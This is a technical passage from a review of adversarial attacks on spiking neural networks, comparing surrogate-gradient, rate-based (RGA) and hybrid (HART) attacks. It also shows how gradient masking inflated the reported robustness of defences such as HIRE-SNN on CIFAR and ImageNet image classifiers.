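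The team tested the finished networks with FGSM and with PGD, which took seven steps of 0.01. These are the accuracies under PGD:

| Network and dataset | White-box: non-spiking | White-box: ordinary spiking | White-box: HIRE | Black-box: non-spiking | Black-box: ordinary spiking | Black-box: HIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | 2.0% | 5.3% | 9.1% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 14.9% |
| ResNet12, CIFAR-10 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 7.8% |
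| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 8.2% | 2.9% | 7.5% | 15.3% | 6.2% | 16.1% |
| ResNet12, CIFAR-100 | 2.8% | 0.6% | 5.3% | 12.0% | 2.0% | 12.1% |

The paper's headline gains are 13.7 points under FGSM and 10.1 under PGD. Both were measured in black-box tests against ordinary spiking networks, which did worse than non-spiking ones in those tests. On CIFAR-100, HIRE networks did little more than match the non-spiking networks under black-box PGD. In white-box tests, HIRE networks kept 19% to 38% accuracy under FGSM but less than 10% under PGD in every case. The paper's claim is thus only that HIRE networks fail a little less often than other undefended networks of the same size.

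### Checks that share a blind spot

Kundu and colleagues also checked their networks for the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had listed, and reported finding none. PGD reduced accuracy more than FGSM, white-box attacks reduced it more than black-box ones, and accuracy fell to about zero as the perturbation budget grew.

These checks compare gradient attacks with each other. If all the attacks use the same surrogate, as seems likely here, a poor surrogate weakens all of them, and they can still rank in the expected order. A very large perturbation budget destroys the image in whatever direction the attacker moves, so the large-budget check doesn't reveal a poor surrogate either.

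Another check is whether random guessing finds adversarial inputs that gradient-based attacks miss. HIRE-SNN counts this check as passed because FGSM and PGD sometimes fool the network, but that does not show how random guessing compares with them.

HIRE-SNN also reports PGD attacks with more steps. VGG5's accuracy kept falling until about 40 steps and then levelled off, so the seven-step accuracies in the table are somewhat too high. The team argued that if incorrect gradients explained the robustness, a longer attack would have broken the defence completely. This argument comes from work on networks with random noise in their weights, where taking many steps averages out some of the noise. A directly encoded network has no such noise. An unsuitable surrogate is wrong in the same way at every step, so an attack that follows it would also level off.

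### Seven surrogates on the same networks

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of the surrogate directly by running Auto-PGD with seven different curves in the backward pass and leaving the forward pass unchanged. The curves were the arctangent, triangle, rectangle and sigmoid described earlier, a Gaussian bell curve, a "fast sigmoid" that avoids computing exponentials, and a piecewise exponential. For each CIFAR network, they attacked 1,000 images that it had classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class.

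The undefended networks were a VGG-16 converted from a non-spiking network, a VGG-16 trained directly, and a SEW ResNet-18, which is a spiking network with shortcut connections. The team also trained its own HIRE networks, a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-100. The attack success rates at a budget of 0.031 were these:

| Surrogate | Converted VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Trained VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | SEW ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | HIRE, CIFAR-10 | HIRE, CIFAR-100 |
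|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.1% | 94.6% | 92.3% | 91.1% | 95.4% |
| Triangle | 93.5% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 80.7% | 95.9% |
| Gaussian | 93.1% | 90.6% | 92.2% | 80.7% | 95.8% |
| Rectangle | 90.2% | 75.1% | 85.1% | 69.1% | 94.9% |
| Fast sigmoid | 83.5% | 17.4% | 83.0% | 93.6% | 80.8% |
| Sigmoid | 41.7% | 78.8% | 64.3% | 65.8% | 37.9% |
| Piecewise exponential | 21.8% | 19.6% | 85.9% | 31.3% | 26.2% |
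| STDB | – | – | – | 98.5% | 68.0% |

Xu and colleagues tried an eighth estimator, STDB (spike-timing-dependent backpropagation), against HIRE. The procedure that Kundu and colleagues used for training has the same name.

Attacking the CIFAR-10 HIRE network with only the piecewise exponential surrogate gives an accuracy of about 61%, while attacking it with STDB gives about 1%. On CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives 49% with the least effective surrogate and 3% with the most effective. Kundu and colleagues never reported an accuracy under attack near 61%, and their own attack had already made most of their networks misclassify nearly every image. But the 60-point gap on CIFAR-10 shows how much the choice of surrogate can inflate the measured accuracy of a network that has almost no robustness.

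HIRE training does not seem to have made these networks much harder to fool. Among the seven surrogates common to all the tests, the most successful one had an attack success rate of 93.6% against HIRE on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.0% to 94.6% against the undefended networks. On CIFAR-100, the rate was 95.9% against HIRE and at least 99.0% against the undefended networks. Even the small gain on CIFAR-100 is uncertain because the networks differ in size and training.

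An attacker has to try several surrogate gradients, because none was reliably effective against every network. Of the seven tested, the fast sigmoid gave the strongest attack against HIRE on CIFAR-10 but the weakest against the directly trained VGG-16. STDB gave the strongest attack on one HIRE network but was weaker than five other surrogates on the other.

The results for the directly trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 also show a classic sign of gradient masking, which is that a much larger perturbation budget barely raises the attack's success rate. With the fast sigmoid, the success rate rose only from 17.8% at a budget of 0.0062 to 19.7% at 0.031, a budget five times as large. With the arctangent, it rose from 61.8% to 99.0%. A team that had tried only the fast sigmoid could have noticed the problem from how little the success rate rose.

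### Why training tolerates a crude surrogate

All of these curves can train a spiking network reasonably well even though they fail in attacks, because training tolerates inaccurate gradients better. Training can fit the weights to the surrogate, and it has no perturbation budget. An update that is only partly right still reduces the error, and the optimiser can take more steps if progress is slow. Each update also averages over a batch of images, so gradient errors specific to one image tend to cancel.

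An attacker has one image and can change each pixel only up to a fixed limit. Suppose that every pixel matters equally and that a surrogate gradient gives the right sign for 60% of them. The 40% that move the wrong way cancel most of the effect, so the attack achieves 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of its possible effect. A limit of 0.031 is then only as effective as a limit of 0.0062 with every sign correct. A gradient direction this accurate would still be usable for training.

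The measured losses are at least that large. On the directly trained VGG-16, an attack using the arctangent surrogate fooled the network on 33.3% of CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 0.0062, while one using the piecewise exponential fooled it on 19.6% with five times the budget.

The surrogate approximation also affects the gradient for the pixels most, because that gradient passes through the surrogate derivatives of every spiking layer, while the gradients for the last layers of weights pass through only a few.

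### Arctangent on CIFAR and on ImageNet

On the two undefended VGG-16 networks, the arctangent had the highest success rate at the full budget on both CIFAR datasets. Its shape may explain this. Xu and colleagues used 1/(1 + π²d²), where d is the distance from the threshold, the same curve as in the worked example of a single neuron. It falls from 1 at the threshold to 0.09 at d = 1, but never reaches zero. Neurons close to the threshold, which a small perturbation can switch on or off, therefore dominate the gradient. The others still contribute a little, so no path through the network is cut off completely.

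The sigmoid in the same tests still has 79% of its peak value at d = 1. Much of the gradient therefore comes from neurons that the attack is unlikely to switch. A rectangle has the opposite fault because it gives no gradient beyond a fixed distance. This account fits the results on the converted VGG-16 well, where the more compact curves reached 90% or more, the fast sigmoid 83.5% and the sigmoid 41.7%.

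It fits the directly trained VGG-16 less well, where the sigmoid reached 78.8% and the fast sigmoid only 17.4%. The height of the curve probably matters too. FGSM and PGD ignore the overall size of a gradient, but inside the network the height changes the balance between routes. With soft reset, a spike lowers the next potential by the threshold θ, so the derivative of V(t+1) with respect to V(t) is

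λ − θg

where g is the surrogate's value. For a neuron with λ = 1 and θ = 1 that is exactly at its threshold, the arctangent gives 1 − 1 = 0 and the sigmoid gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. So the two curves disagree about how much the earlier timesteps count, and the disagreement multiplies over time. The directly trained VGG-16 ran for 20 timesteps on CIFAR-10, while the SEW ResNet ran for four.

The ranking also covers only the particular curve widths and heights that Xu and colleagues tested. A sigmoid four times as sharp would have a peak of 1, like the arctangent, and might have done much better. The arctangent is a reasonable choice for a first attack, but the experiment doesn't show that its shape is best when every curve has its best width.

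On ImageNet, the piecewise exponential surrogate produced the most successful attacks by a small margin, although it had been one of the two worst on every undefended VGG-16. At a budget of 0.0062, attacks using it fooled a SEW ResNet-18 on 81.2% of 2,000 images, compared with 79.7% for the arctangent, a difference of 30 images. On another spiking ResNet-18, the rates were 70.4% and 67.8%. At a budget of 0.031, both surrogates reached at least 99.7% on both networks.

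Architecture may explain more of this reversal than the dataset. Both ImageNet networks in the comparison were ResNets, whose shortcuts let a gradient skip some spiking layers, so fewer surrogate derivatives multiply along those paths. The piecewise exponential had already reached 85.9% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, against about 20% on the VGG-16 networks. The arctangent was not the most effective surrogate on that ResNet either, though it trailed the triangle by only seven images in 1,000. Running all seven surrogates against a VGG on ImageNet would have shown whether the dataset has a separate effect.

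### Three other defences

Xu and colleagues gave three further defences the same test.

Fisher information measures how strongly a network's output depends on its weights. As a spiking network trains, this information moves from later timesteps to earlier ones, and networks where this happens might be more robust. Temporal Information Concentration (TIC) encourages the shift through the training loss, (1/T) Σ |Lₜ − α|, where Lₜ is the error at timestep t. Xu and colleagues set α to 0.001 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0001 on CIFAR-100.

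Friendly adversarial training, developed for non-spiking networks, generates training inputs with PGD but stops soon after the network misclassifies an input. This avoids training on the most extreme cases and is meant to preserve clean accuracy. Diffusion-aided adversarial training adds synthetic images from a diffusion model, 10 million for CIFAR-10 and 1 million for CIFAR-100. Its loss penalises mistakes on the original images and changes in the network's predictions when an attacker perturbs those images.

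The next table compares these defences with HIRE, using the worst and the best surrogate for Auto-PGD in each case. The last two columns give estimated robust accuracy, which is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacked images that the model still classified correctly.

| Defence and dataset | Clean accuracy | Success, worst surrogate | Success, best surrogate | Accuracy left, worst surrogate | Accuracy left, best surrogate |
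|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRE, CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 31.3% | 98.5% | 61.1% | 1.3% |
| HIRE, CIFAR-100 | 66.1% | 26.2% | 95.9% | 48.8% | 2.7% |
| TIC, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.3% | 0% |
| TIC, CIFAR-100 | 72.1% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Friendly, CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | 54.6% | 73.2% | 33.2% | 19.6% |
| Friendly, CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 82.2% | 90.6% | 7.3% | 3.8% |
| Diffusion-aided, CIFAR-10 | 66.8% | 34.1% | 56.0% | 44.0% | 29.4% |
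| Diffusion-aided, CIFAR-100 | 41.0% | 44.8% | 64.3% | 22.6% | 14.6% |

TIC failed against every surrogate, so the problem there is a lack of robustness, not masking. One reason may be that its error target of 0.001 is so close to zero, the target in ordinary training.

The two methods that train on strong adversarial inputs kept some accuracy under attack. Diffusion-aided training kept about 29% on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy was more than 20 points below HIRE's. Even for this network, an attack using the least effective surrogate gradient would have overestimated robustness by almost 15 points.

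A good surrogate does not make up for a poor attack algorithm. With 40 steps of ordinary PGD, the best surrogate fooled the diffusion-aided CIFAR-10 network on 38.7% of images, compared with 56.0% for Auto-PGD. For the network trained with friendly adversarial training, the rates were 47.9% and 73.2%. Another reason the accuracies in the table are upper limits is that each comes from using one surrogate on all the images, while an attacker may use whichever surrogate works on each image.

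Xu and colleagues took that idea further with an attack that can switch surrogates at every step. It tries a step with each one, runs the unaltered network forwards, and keeps the step that increases the error most. They tested it on pairs of networks and counted only inputs that fooled both. Against a diffusion-aided and a friendly network on CIFAR-10, success rose from 23.2% with the arctangent alone to 29.7% with seven surrogates. When the pair was a friendly network and a HIRE network, several surrogates raised it from 22.6% to 47.1%. (Wang and colleagues later had the surrogate itself adapt during the attack.)

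### Networks trained with random feedback

A backward pass can be wrong in more places than the spike. Ordinary backpropagation sends the error back through the same weights that carried the signal forwards. Biological neurons have no obvious way to do this, and it is awkward for chips that train themselves, so researchers have devised "local" learning rules that avoid it. Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *Toward Spiking Neural Network Local Learning Modules Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, examined three:

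- Feedback alignment sends the error back layer by layer but replaces the weights with fixed random numbers.
- Direct feedback alignment uses fixed random numbers to send the output error straight to each layer.
- Local error gives each layer an error of its own, which it computes from a random readout of that layer's spikes.

Training works surprisingly well despite this. A small spiking network, a widened LeNet-5, reached 74.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation, 71.2% with feedback alignment, 68.2% with direct feedback alignment and 63.2% with local error. On MNIST, all four methods reached about 98% or more.

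Lin and Sengupta ran FGSM on LeNet-5 and replaced the true weights in the backward pass with random ones, one layer at a time. The attack weakened with each replacement until four layers were random, then levelled off. With direct feedback alignment and local error, the gradient for the pixels uses the true weights of only the first layer. An attacker who reuses the training procedure therefore finds few adversarial inputs, so the locally trained networks look more robust than those trained with backpropagation.

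A white-box attacker does not have to reuse it. The team's "hybrid" attack copies the trained weights into a network of the same shape and computes the gradient there by ordinary backpropagation, using a surrogate for the spike. The copy has the same weights and neurons as the target, so it computes the same outputs, and the attack amounts to a white-box attack on the target with a better backward pass. Lin and Sengupta instead describe it as exploiting the transfer of adversarial inputs between networks.

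The hybrid attack was more effective than the usual ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and DVS Gesture, a set of hand movements recorded with an event camera. It was also more effective with PGD, when the attacker had to work from a separately trained network, and on non-spiking networks. Lin and Sengupta concluded that the apparent robustness of local learning was largely due to masked gradients. They also warned that adversarial training with the usual attacks would prepare locally trained networks only for weak adversarial inputs.

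Their own attacks were still weak. FGSM takes one step, and their PGD took three steps of 0.07, each more than twice the smallest budget they used on CIFAR-10. Steps that large don't allow fine adjustment. The true robustness of these networks is therefore probably lower than even the hybrid attack indicates.

The same caution applies to a difference that remained under the hybrid FGSM attack, where non-spiking networks lost more accuracy than spiking ones. Lin and Sengupta attribute this to the spiking networks' all-or-nothing outputs. The two kinds of network had nearly equal clean accuracy, which makes the comparison fairer than many. But the attacker again had exact gradients only for the non-spiking networks, and Lin and Sengupta did not test how much of the difference would disappear with other surrogate gradients.

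## An attack that follows firing rates

The surrogate gradients in these comparisons act on every neuron at every timestep, so their errors compound across layers and timesteps. Bu and colleagues reasoned that if a spiking network passes on information only through the number of its spikes, an attacker can ignore their timing and compute the gradient from firing rates alone. They called the resulting attack Rate Gradient Approximation (RGA).

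### Shuffling the spikes

To test whether timing matters, the team randomly shuffled each neuron's output spikes across timesteps in trained VGG-11 networks. A neuron that fired at timesteps 2, 3 and 7 might instead fire at 1, 5 and 8. Its spike count stays the same, but its timing no longer carries any information. The shuffled accuracies are averages over ten runs. The last row uses CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of CIFAR-10.

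| Training | Timesteps | λ | Reset | Accuracy | Accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted | 16 | 1.0 | soft | 93.25% | 93.36% |
| STBP | 8 | 1.0 | soft | 92.75% | 92.09% |
| STBP | 8 | 1.0 | hard (to zero) | 93.06% | 92.21% |
| STBP | 8 | 0.9 | hard | 93.03% | 92.55% |
| STBP | 8 | 0.5 | hard | 91.48% | 91.23% |
| STBP, event data | 10 | 0.9 | hard | 77.00% | 75.40% |

No network lost more than 0.9 points on still images, and the one trained on event data lost 1.6. These networks therefore carry almost all their information in their spike counts.

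The small loss at λ = 0.5 is surprising, because a single neuron with that much leak is sensitive to the order of its inputs. With a threshold of 1, two inputs of 0.7 at consecutive timesteps bring its potential to 1.05, so it fires. If an empty timestep separates them, the potential only reaches 0.875. But in a deep network, most neurons add up hundreds of inputs. Shuffling each input separately spreads the total fairly evenly over time, which is probably why the order hardly matters.

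The result is only about spiking networks trained on images. With direct encoding, the input has no timing to learn from. In *Beyond Rate Coding*, Yu, Sun and Goodman (2025) removed the spike-count information from two sets of speech recordings and left only the timing. Spiking networks trained with surrogate gradients performed well above chance on these recordings, while purely rate-based models did not.

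A later training method supports the finding for image networks. *Advancing Training Efficiency of Deep Spiking Neural Networks through Rate-based Backpropagation* (2024) trains these networks with gradients of averaged activity, which takes less memory and computation than backpropagation through every timestep.

The shuffling test's result may not hold for adversarial images, because the test used clean images, most of which a good network classifies by a wide margin. An adversarial image lies close to the border between two classes, where a different spike order might still change the answer. An attack that uses only spike counts could miss the part of the gradient that depends on spike order.

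### Leaving time out of the backward pass

A simpler rate-based attack already existed. Ding, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *SNN-RAT*, suspected that the apparent resistance of spiking networks was a case of gradient masking, and compared three ways to compute the gradient:

- The ReLU copy is the method of the 2019 Purdue study.
- STBP is the usual surrogate-gradient attack.
- Backward pass through rate runs the spiking network forwards as STBP does, but treats all timesteps as equivalent in the backward pass. It replaces the derivative of one layer's average firing rate with respect to the previous layer's by a constant, 1/T, where T is the number of timesteps. The justification is that the rates of adjacent layers are nearly proportional when neurons do not leak.

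The targets were undefended networks with eight timesteps and direct encoding. With a budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps of 0.01, they kept these accuracies:

| Network and dataset | Attack | ReLU copy | Through rate | STBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 54.3% | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 37.3% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 37.7% | 7.9% | 7.6% |
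| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-100 | PGD | 43.9% | 0.05% | 0.00% |

The ReLU copy made networks with almost no robustness look moderately robust. With this copy, PGD did less damage than FGSM on the WideResNet, which is a classic sign of masking. The 2019 study's white-box scores for spiking networks were probably far too high for the same reason, although its networks used Poisson encoding.

The constant 1/T worked about as well as STBP in one-step attacks, and STBP took nearly three times as long to compute. The constant was less effective against networks that Ding and colleagues had trained on adversarial inputs while keeping the weights from amplifying perturbations. A VGG-11 trained this way kept 34.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with the rate gradient, but only 21.2% with STBP. Testing the defence with the rate gradient alone would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by almost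 14 percentage points.

### The slope of a firing rate

RGA replaces the single constant with a slope that depends on the neuron's leak and the amount of input it receives.

Let rᵢ be the firing rate of neuron i, meaning its number of spikes divided by T. If the neurons j of the previous layer fire at rates rⱼ, the average input to neuron i is

Iᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼrⱼ + bᵢ

where wᵢⱼ are the weights and bᵢ is a constant input. This equation is exact, because a neuron simply adds up its weighted inputs. The approximation comes in the next step, which treats the firing rate as a function of the average input alone, rᵢ = f(Iᵢ). The chain rule then gives

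∂L/∂rⱼ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂rᵢ) · f′(Iᵢ) · wᵢⱼ

where L is the network's error. The attacker starts at the output and applies this formula once per layer. With direct encoding, the "rates" that enter the network are the pixel values themselves, so the last application yields the gradient for the pixels.

Only the slope f′ is missing. For an integrate-and-fire neuron with threshold θ and constant input I, the firing rate is I/θ, but it can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. The curve is therefore flat for inputs above θ. When Bu and colleagues sampled neurons from a trained VGG-11, they found that this flat part would wrongly give many of them a slope of zero. A neuron whose average input exceeds the threshold may still fire at less than the maximum rate if the input arrives unevenly. They therefore stretched the sloping part of the curve by a factor β:

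f′(I) = 1/(βθ) for 0 ≤ I ≤ βθ, and 0 elsewhere

The curve for a leaky neuron is the formula that Sharmin and colleagues had used to link leak to spike rate. It is harder to use, because its slope is zero below an input of (1 − λ)θ and approaches infinity just above that point. Bu and colleagues replaced the curve with two straight segments. One starts at the origin and rises with a small slope γ until I = (1 − λ)θ. The other continues from there to a rate of 1 at I = βθ. The slopes are

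- f′(I) = γ for 0 ≤ I ≤ (1 − λ)θ
- f′(I) = [1 − γθ(1 − λ)] / [(β + λ − 1)θ] for (1 − λ)θ < I ≤ βθ
- f′(I) = 0 elsewhere

With λ = 1, the lower segment disappears and the formula becomes the one for a neuron without leak.

The team used β = 2 and γ = 0.2 throughout. For the neuron in the first worked example, with θ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the segments meet at an input of 0.5. The slope is 0.2 below that point and (1 − 0.1)/1.5 = 0.6 above it. At an input of 0.52, the neuron's true derivative was zero, but RGA assigns it 0.6. Suppose the network's error would fall by 1 for each unit increase in this neuron's rate, and one of the neuron's inputs has a weight of 0.5. The gradient passed back along that connection is −1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3, so an attacker who wants a larger error reduces that input. The gradient would be −0.1 if the neuron's average input were 0.40, and zero if it were above 2.

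The small slope below 0.5 exists because real inputs fluctuate. A constant input of 0.40 never fires this neuron, since its potential levels off at 0.8. But if four timesteps' worth of that input arrives at once, the potential jumps to 1.6 and the neuron fires.

The backward pass needs one slope per neuron instead of one per neuron at each timestep, and the attacker does not have to store the membrane potentials from the whole run.

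### One step or five

The team compared RGA with STBP attacks on networks with direct encoding and eight timesteps. The budget was 8/255, and PGD took five steps of 2/255. For the black-box tests, they made the adversarial inputs on another spiking network. These were the attack success rates:

| Network and dataset | λ | FGSM, white-box: STBP | RGA | FGSM, black-box: STBP | RGA | PGD, white-box: STBP | RGA |
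|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 86.3% | 93.7% | 68.0% | 73.3% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 89.9% | 94.4% | 73.4% | 77.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-17, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 84.2% | 92.9% | 67.1% | 80.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 92.9% | 94.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-17, CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 85.7% | 92.1% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

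The attack success rates cover only images that the network had classified correctly. On the first VGG-11, FGSM fooled the network on 8,029 of 9,306 such images with STBP gradients and on 8,723 with RGA. Accuracy on the whole test set was therefore 12.8% with STBP gradients and 5.8% with RGA, so more than half of the apparent robustness to FGSM came from the poor STBP gradients.

Five steps of PGD left 47 of 10,000 images correctly classified with STBP gradients and 16 with RGA. Almost every image that these undefended networks classify correctly therefore has an adversarial input within 8/255, and no later improvement in attacks was needed to show this. The choice between the two gradients only affects how quickly an attacker finds such an input. Even a crude gradient is enough when the attacker can recompute it after each step and there are so many adversarial inputs to find.

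The gain in black-box tests was largest on the ResNets, at 13 points on CIFAR-10 under FGSM. Two networks that learn the same task from different starting weights probably differ less in which features raise their firing rates than in exactly when they spike. If so, a gradient that leaves out spike timing would transfer better between them.

In the "time-extended" variant, the attacker computes the gradient over two or three times the usual number of timesteps, then tests the adversarial image on the network with its usual number. This might help because a longer run gives a better estimate of the firing rates, and therefore of the average inputs that determine the slopes. For example, with an input of 0.52, the example neuron first fires at step 5, so its rate is zero over four timesteps and 1/8 over eight, which is closer to its long-run rate of 1/5.

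Doubling the timesteps raised the success of FGSM with RGA on the first VGG-11 from 93.7% to 94.7%. With STBP gradients, success fell from 86.3% to 86.1%. STBP has to backpropagate through more timesteps in a longer run, which gives errors more places to build up. The variant makes a larger difference for Poisson-encoded inputs, whose rates are noisy.

### HART: putting timing back

RGA assumes that neurons with the same average input fire at the same rate. Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*, give a counterexample using an integrate-and-fire neuron with a threshold of 1 and a soft reset. It receives spikes from two other neurons, with weights of 1.5 and −0.5. Each sends three spikes over six timesteps, so the average input is 0.5 whenever the spikes arrive.

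| Order of the inputs | Output spikes |
|---|---|
| Alternating, positive first | 3 |
| Three positive, then three negative | 4 |
| Three negative, then three positive | 2 |

RGA gives the neuron a slope of 0.5 in all three cases.

To measure how much firing rates vary in this way, Hao and colleagues grouped neurons by average input and calculated the variance, within each group, of firing rate divided by average input. If membrane potentials are uniformly distributed, this variance is proportional to

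[(T − 1)(1 − λ)² + 1] / T²

The variance grows as the leak increases or the number of timesteps falls. With eight timesteps, it is 2.75 times as large at λ = 0.5 as without leak. Hao and colleagues interpret it as timing information that the network retains. But in the shuffling test, the network with λ = 0.5 lost the least accuracy of all the trained networks when its spike order was destroyed. The variance shows that timing affects how often a neuron fires, but it doesn't show that the network uses timing to recognise images. It still matters to an attacker, because a slope based only on the average input will be wrong for many neurons.

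The hybrid attack, HART, keeps the spiking network's ordinary forward pass and changes the backward pass in two ways. It cuts the routes from one timestep to the next, through which STBP sends part of the error. It then averages the gradient that each neuron receives over all timesteps and uses this average at every timestep. The result is again a single slope per neuron:

slope = (1/T) Σₜ g(V(t) − θ)

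Here V(t) is the membrane potential before any reset and g is the triangular surrogate. RGA takes the slope from an idealised curve, whereas HART calculates it from the neuron's actual potentials as it processes the image. The attacker can add up the surrogate values during the forward pass, so the backward pass still runs only once per layer.

The width of the triangle, measured from the threshold to either end, controls how much timing matters. The example neuron with λ = 0.5, run for four timesteps, gets these slopes:

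| Constant input | RGA | HART, width 1 | HART, width 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.19 |

A wide triangle weights the two inputs almost equally, while a narrow one gives more than twice the weight to the neuron that came close to firing. Hao and colleagues found that leaky networks need a narrower triangle, and they recommend testing several evenly spaced widths to find the best one.

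Their comparison covers all the gradients discussed so far. The table gives white-box success rates for VGG-11 and ResNet-17 with λ = 0.9. PGD took ten steps against the adversarially trained networks.

| Target | Attack | ReLU copy | Through rate | STBP | RGA | HART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 70.6% | 88.4% | 89.9% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-17, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 44.3% | 85.1% | 84.2% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
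| Adversarially trained VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 20.8% | 61.5% | 78.6% | 74.4% | 83.5% |
| Adversarially trained VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | PGD | 27.6% | 72.0% | 86.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% |

On undefended networks, PGD with HART succeeded at least 99.9% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The adversarially trained networks are a better test of a gradient. The one for CIFAR-10 had 90.0% clean accuracy. Under PGD, its accuracy was 71% with the ReLU copy, 23% with RGA, 19% with STBP and 15% with HART. When Hao and colleagues restarted the HART attack five times from random points and counted an image as fooled if any run succeeded, accuracy fell to 11%, so the single run had missed some adversarial inputs.

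RGA did worse than plain STBP on both defended networks, as the simpler rate gradient had in tests by Ding and colleagues. Wang and colleagues later found that rate-based attacks also do worse than STBP at 100 iterations.

Step size may explain why RGA does so well with FGSM and less well with PGD. FGSM uses the whole budget in one step, and a broad straight line approximates a firing rate's response to a large change fairly well. PGD makes small corrections, whose effects depend more on which neurons are near their thresholds at that moment. Consistent with this, at a smaller budget of 2/255, RGA had a lower success rate than STBP even with FGSM (45.8% against 49.2% at λ = 0.5, and 44.5% against 46.4% without leak).

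Part of HART's lead comes from tuning. Hao and colleagues chose the triangle's width for each target, but the STBP attacks in their main comparison reused the surrogate from training. When they tuned the width for STBP too, its FGSM success on the VGG-11 without leak rose from 86.3% to 90.4%, compared with 96.2% for HART. Tuning accounts for about four points of the original ten-point gap. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) likewise reports that an attacker who varies the surrogate's shape can do better than one who keeps the training surrogate.

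### The leak test, repeated

Sharmin and colleagues had argued that leak shrinks perturbations, but a measurement by Kundu and colleagues had already cast doubt on this. Kundu's team passed one clean CIFAR-10 image and its adversarial version through two spiking VGG5 networks, and the difference between the spikes did not always shrink from layer to layer.

To test the claim, Bu and colleagues trained six spiking VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10, with leak settings λ from 0.5 to 1, and a non-spiking VGG-11 with quantised (rounded) activations. They then ran white-box FGSM attacks on all seven. With STBP gradients, the success rates on the spiking networks fluctuated around the rate on the non-spiking one, but with RGA they were higher at every leak setting.

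The attack success rates for three of these settings suggest what had happened:

| λ | STBP | RGA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| 0.9 | 89.9% | 94.4% |
| 1.0 | 86.3% | 93.7% |

Under STBP, the network without leak looks the most robust, which is the reverse of the earlier claim. Under RGA, the three networks are about equally robust. Most of leak's apparent effect on robustness therefore came from its effect on the attacker's gradient. A likely reason is that without leak, the gradient fades more slowly as it passes back through time, so it accumulates more errors from the surrogate.

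The non-spiking baseline is less reliable than it seems. It rounds its activations, and rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the attack on this network presumably used an approximate gradient too. *Defensive Quantization* found that rounding activations can also make a network easier to fool. The comparison shows that leak gave the spiking networks no advantage under a one-step attack, but it does not establish that they are less robust than an ordinary ReLU network.

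*Understanding the Functional Roles of Modelling Components in Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its experiments, attacks succeeded less often as the leak increased, while the type of reset made little difference. If those attacks used the same surrogate at every leak setting, the result could again reflect gradient quality.

A smaller budget and several attacks give a better comparison, because PGD at 8/255 succeeds on nearly every image regardless of leak. Hao and colleagues ran PGD at 2/255 with STBP, RGA and HART gradients. The highest success rate among the three was 78.3% on the VGG-11 with λ = 0.5 and 65.6% on the one without leak, which left them with accuracies of 19.8% and 32.0%. Some of this gap may exist because HART works particularly well on leaky neurons, since it did no better than STBP on the network without leak. But if leak offered substantial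 protection, the leaky network should have had the higher accuracy under attack.

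## Random Poisson inputs under averaging attacks

Most of the attacks described so far targeted directly encoded networks, which give the same output each time they process the same image. Poisson encoding makes the output random, and Sharmin and colleagues credited it with much of the robustness they reported. Random spikes could protect a network by masking the attacker's change to the image, or they could merely add noise to the gradient the attacker computes. In the second case, averaging the gradient over many runs should remove the protection.

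### The noise on one pixel

Over T timesteps, the spike rate of a Poisson-encoded pixel with brightness p has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/T. Here is how the standard deviation compares with an attacker's change of 8/255, or 0.031:

| Timesteps | Standard deviation at p = 0.5 | 8/255 as a share of it | Standard deviation at p = 0.1 | 8/255 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 13% | 0.150 | 21% |
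| 16 | 0.125 | 25% | 0.075 | 42% |
| 100 | 0.050 | 63% | 0.030 | 105% |

With four timesteps, the noise on a mid-grey pixel is eight times as large as the attacker's change. Across a whole image, however, coordinated changes outweigh the noise, as in the earlier example of a three-by-three patch, and they do so by more as images get larger. If all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image are mid-grey and matter equally, the combined change is 3,072 times the change to one value, while the combined noise is only about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) the noise on one value. The combined change is then seven standard deviations of the combined noise. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet, it is 49 standard deviations.

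The noise also disappears for fully black and fully white values. A black pixel never spikes, so an attacker who brightens 3,072 black values by 8/255 raises the spike count over four timesteps from zero to about 385.

### Getting a gradient through the encoder

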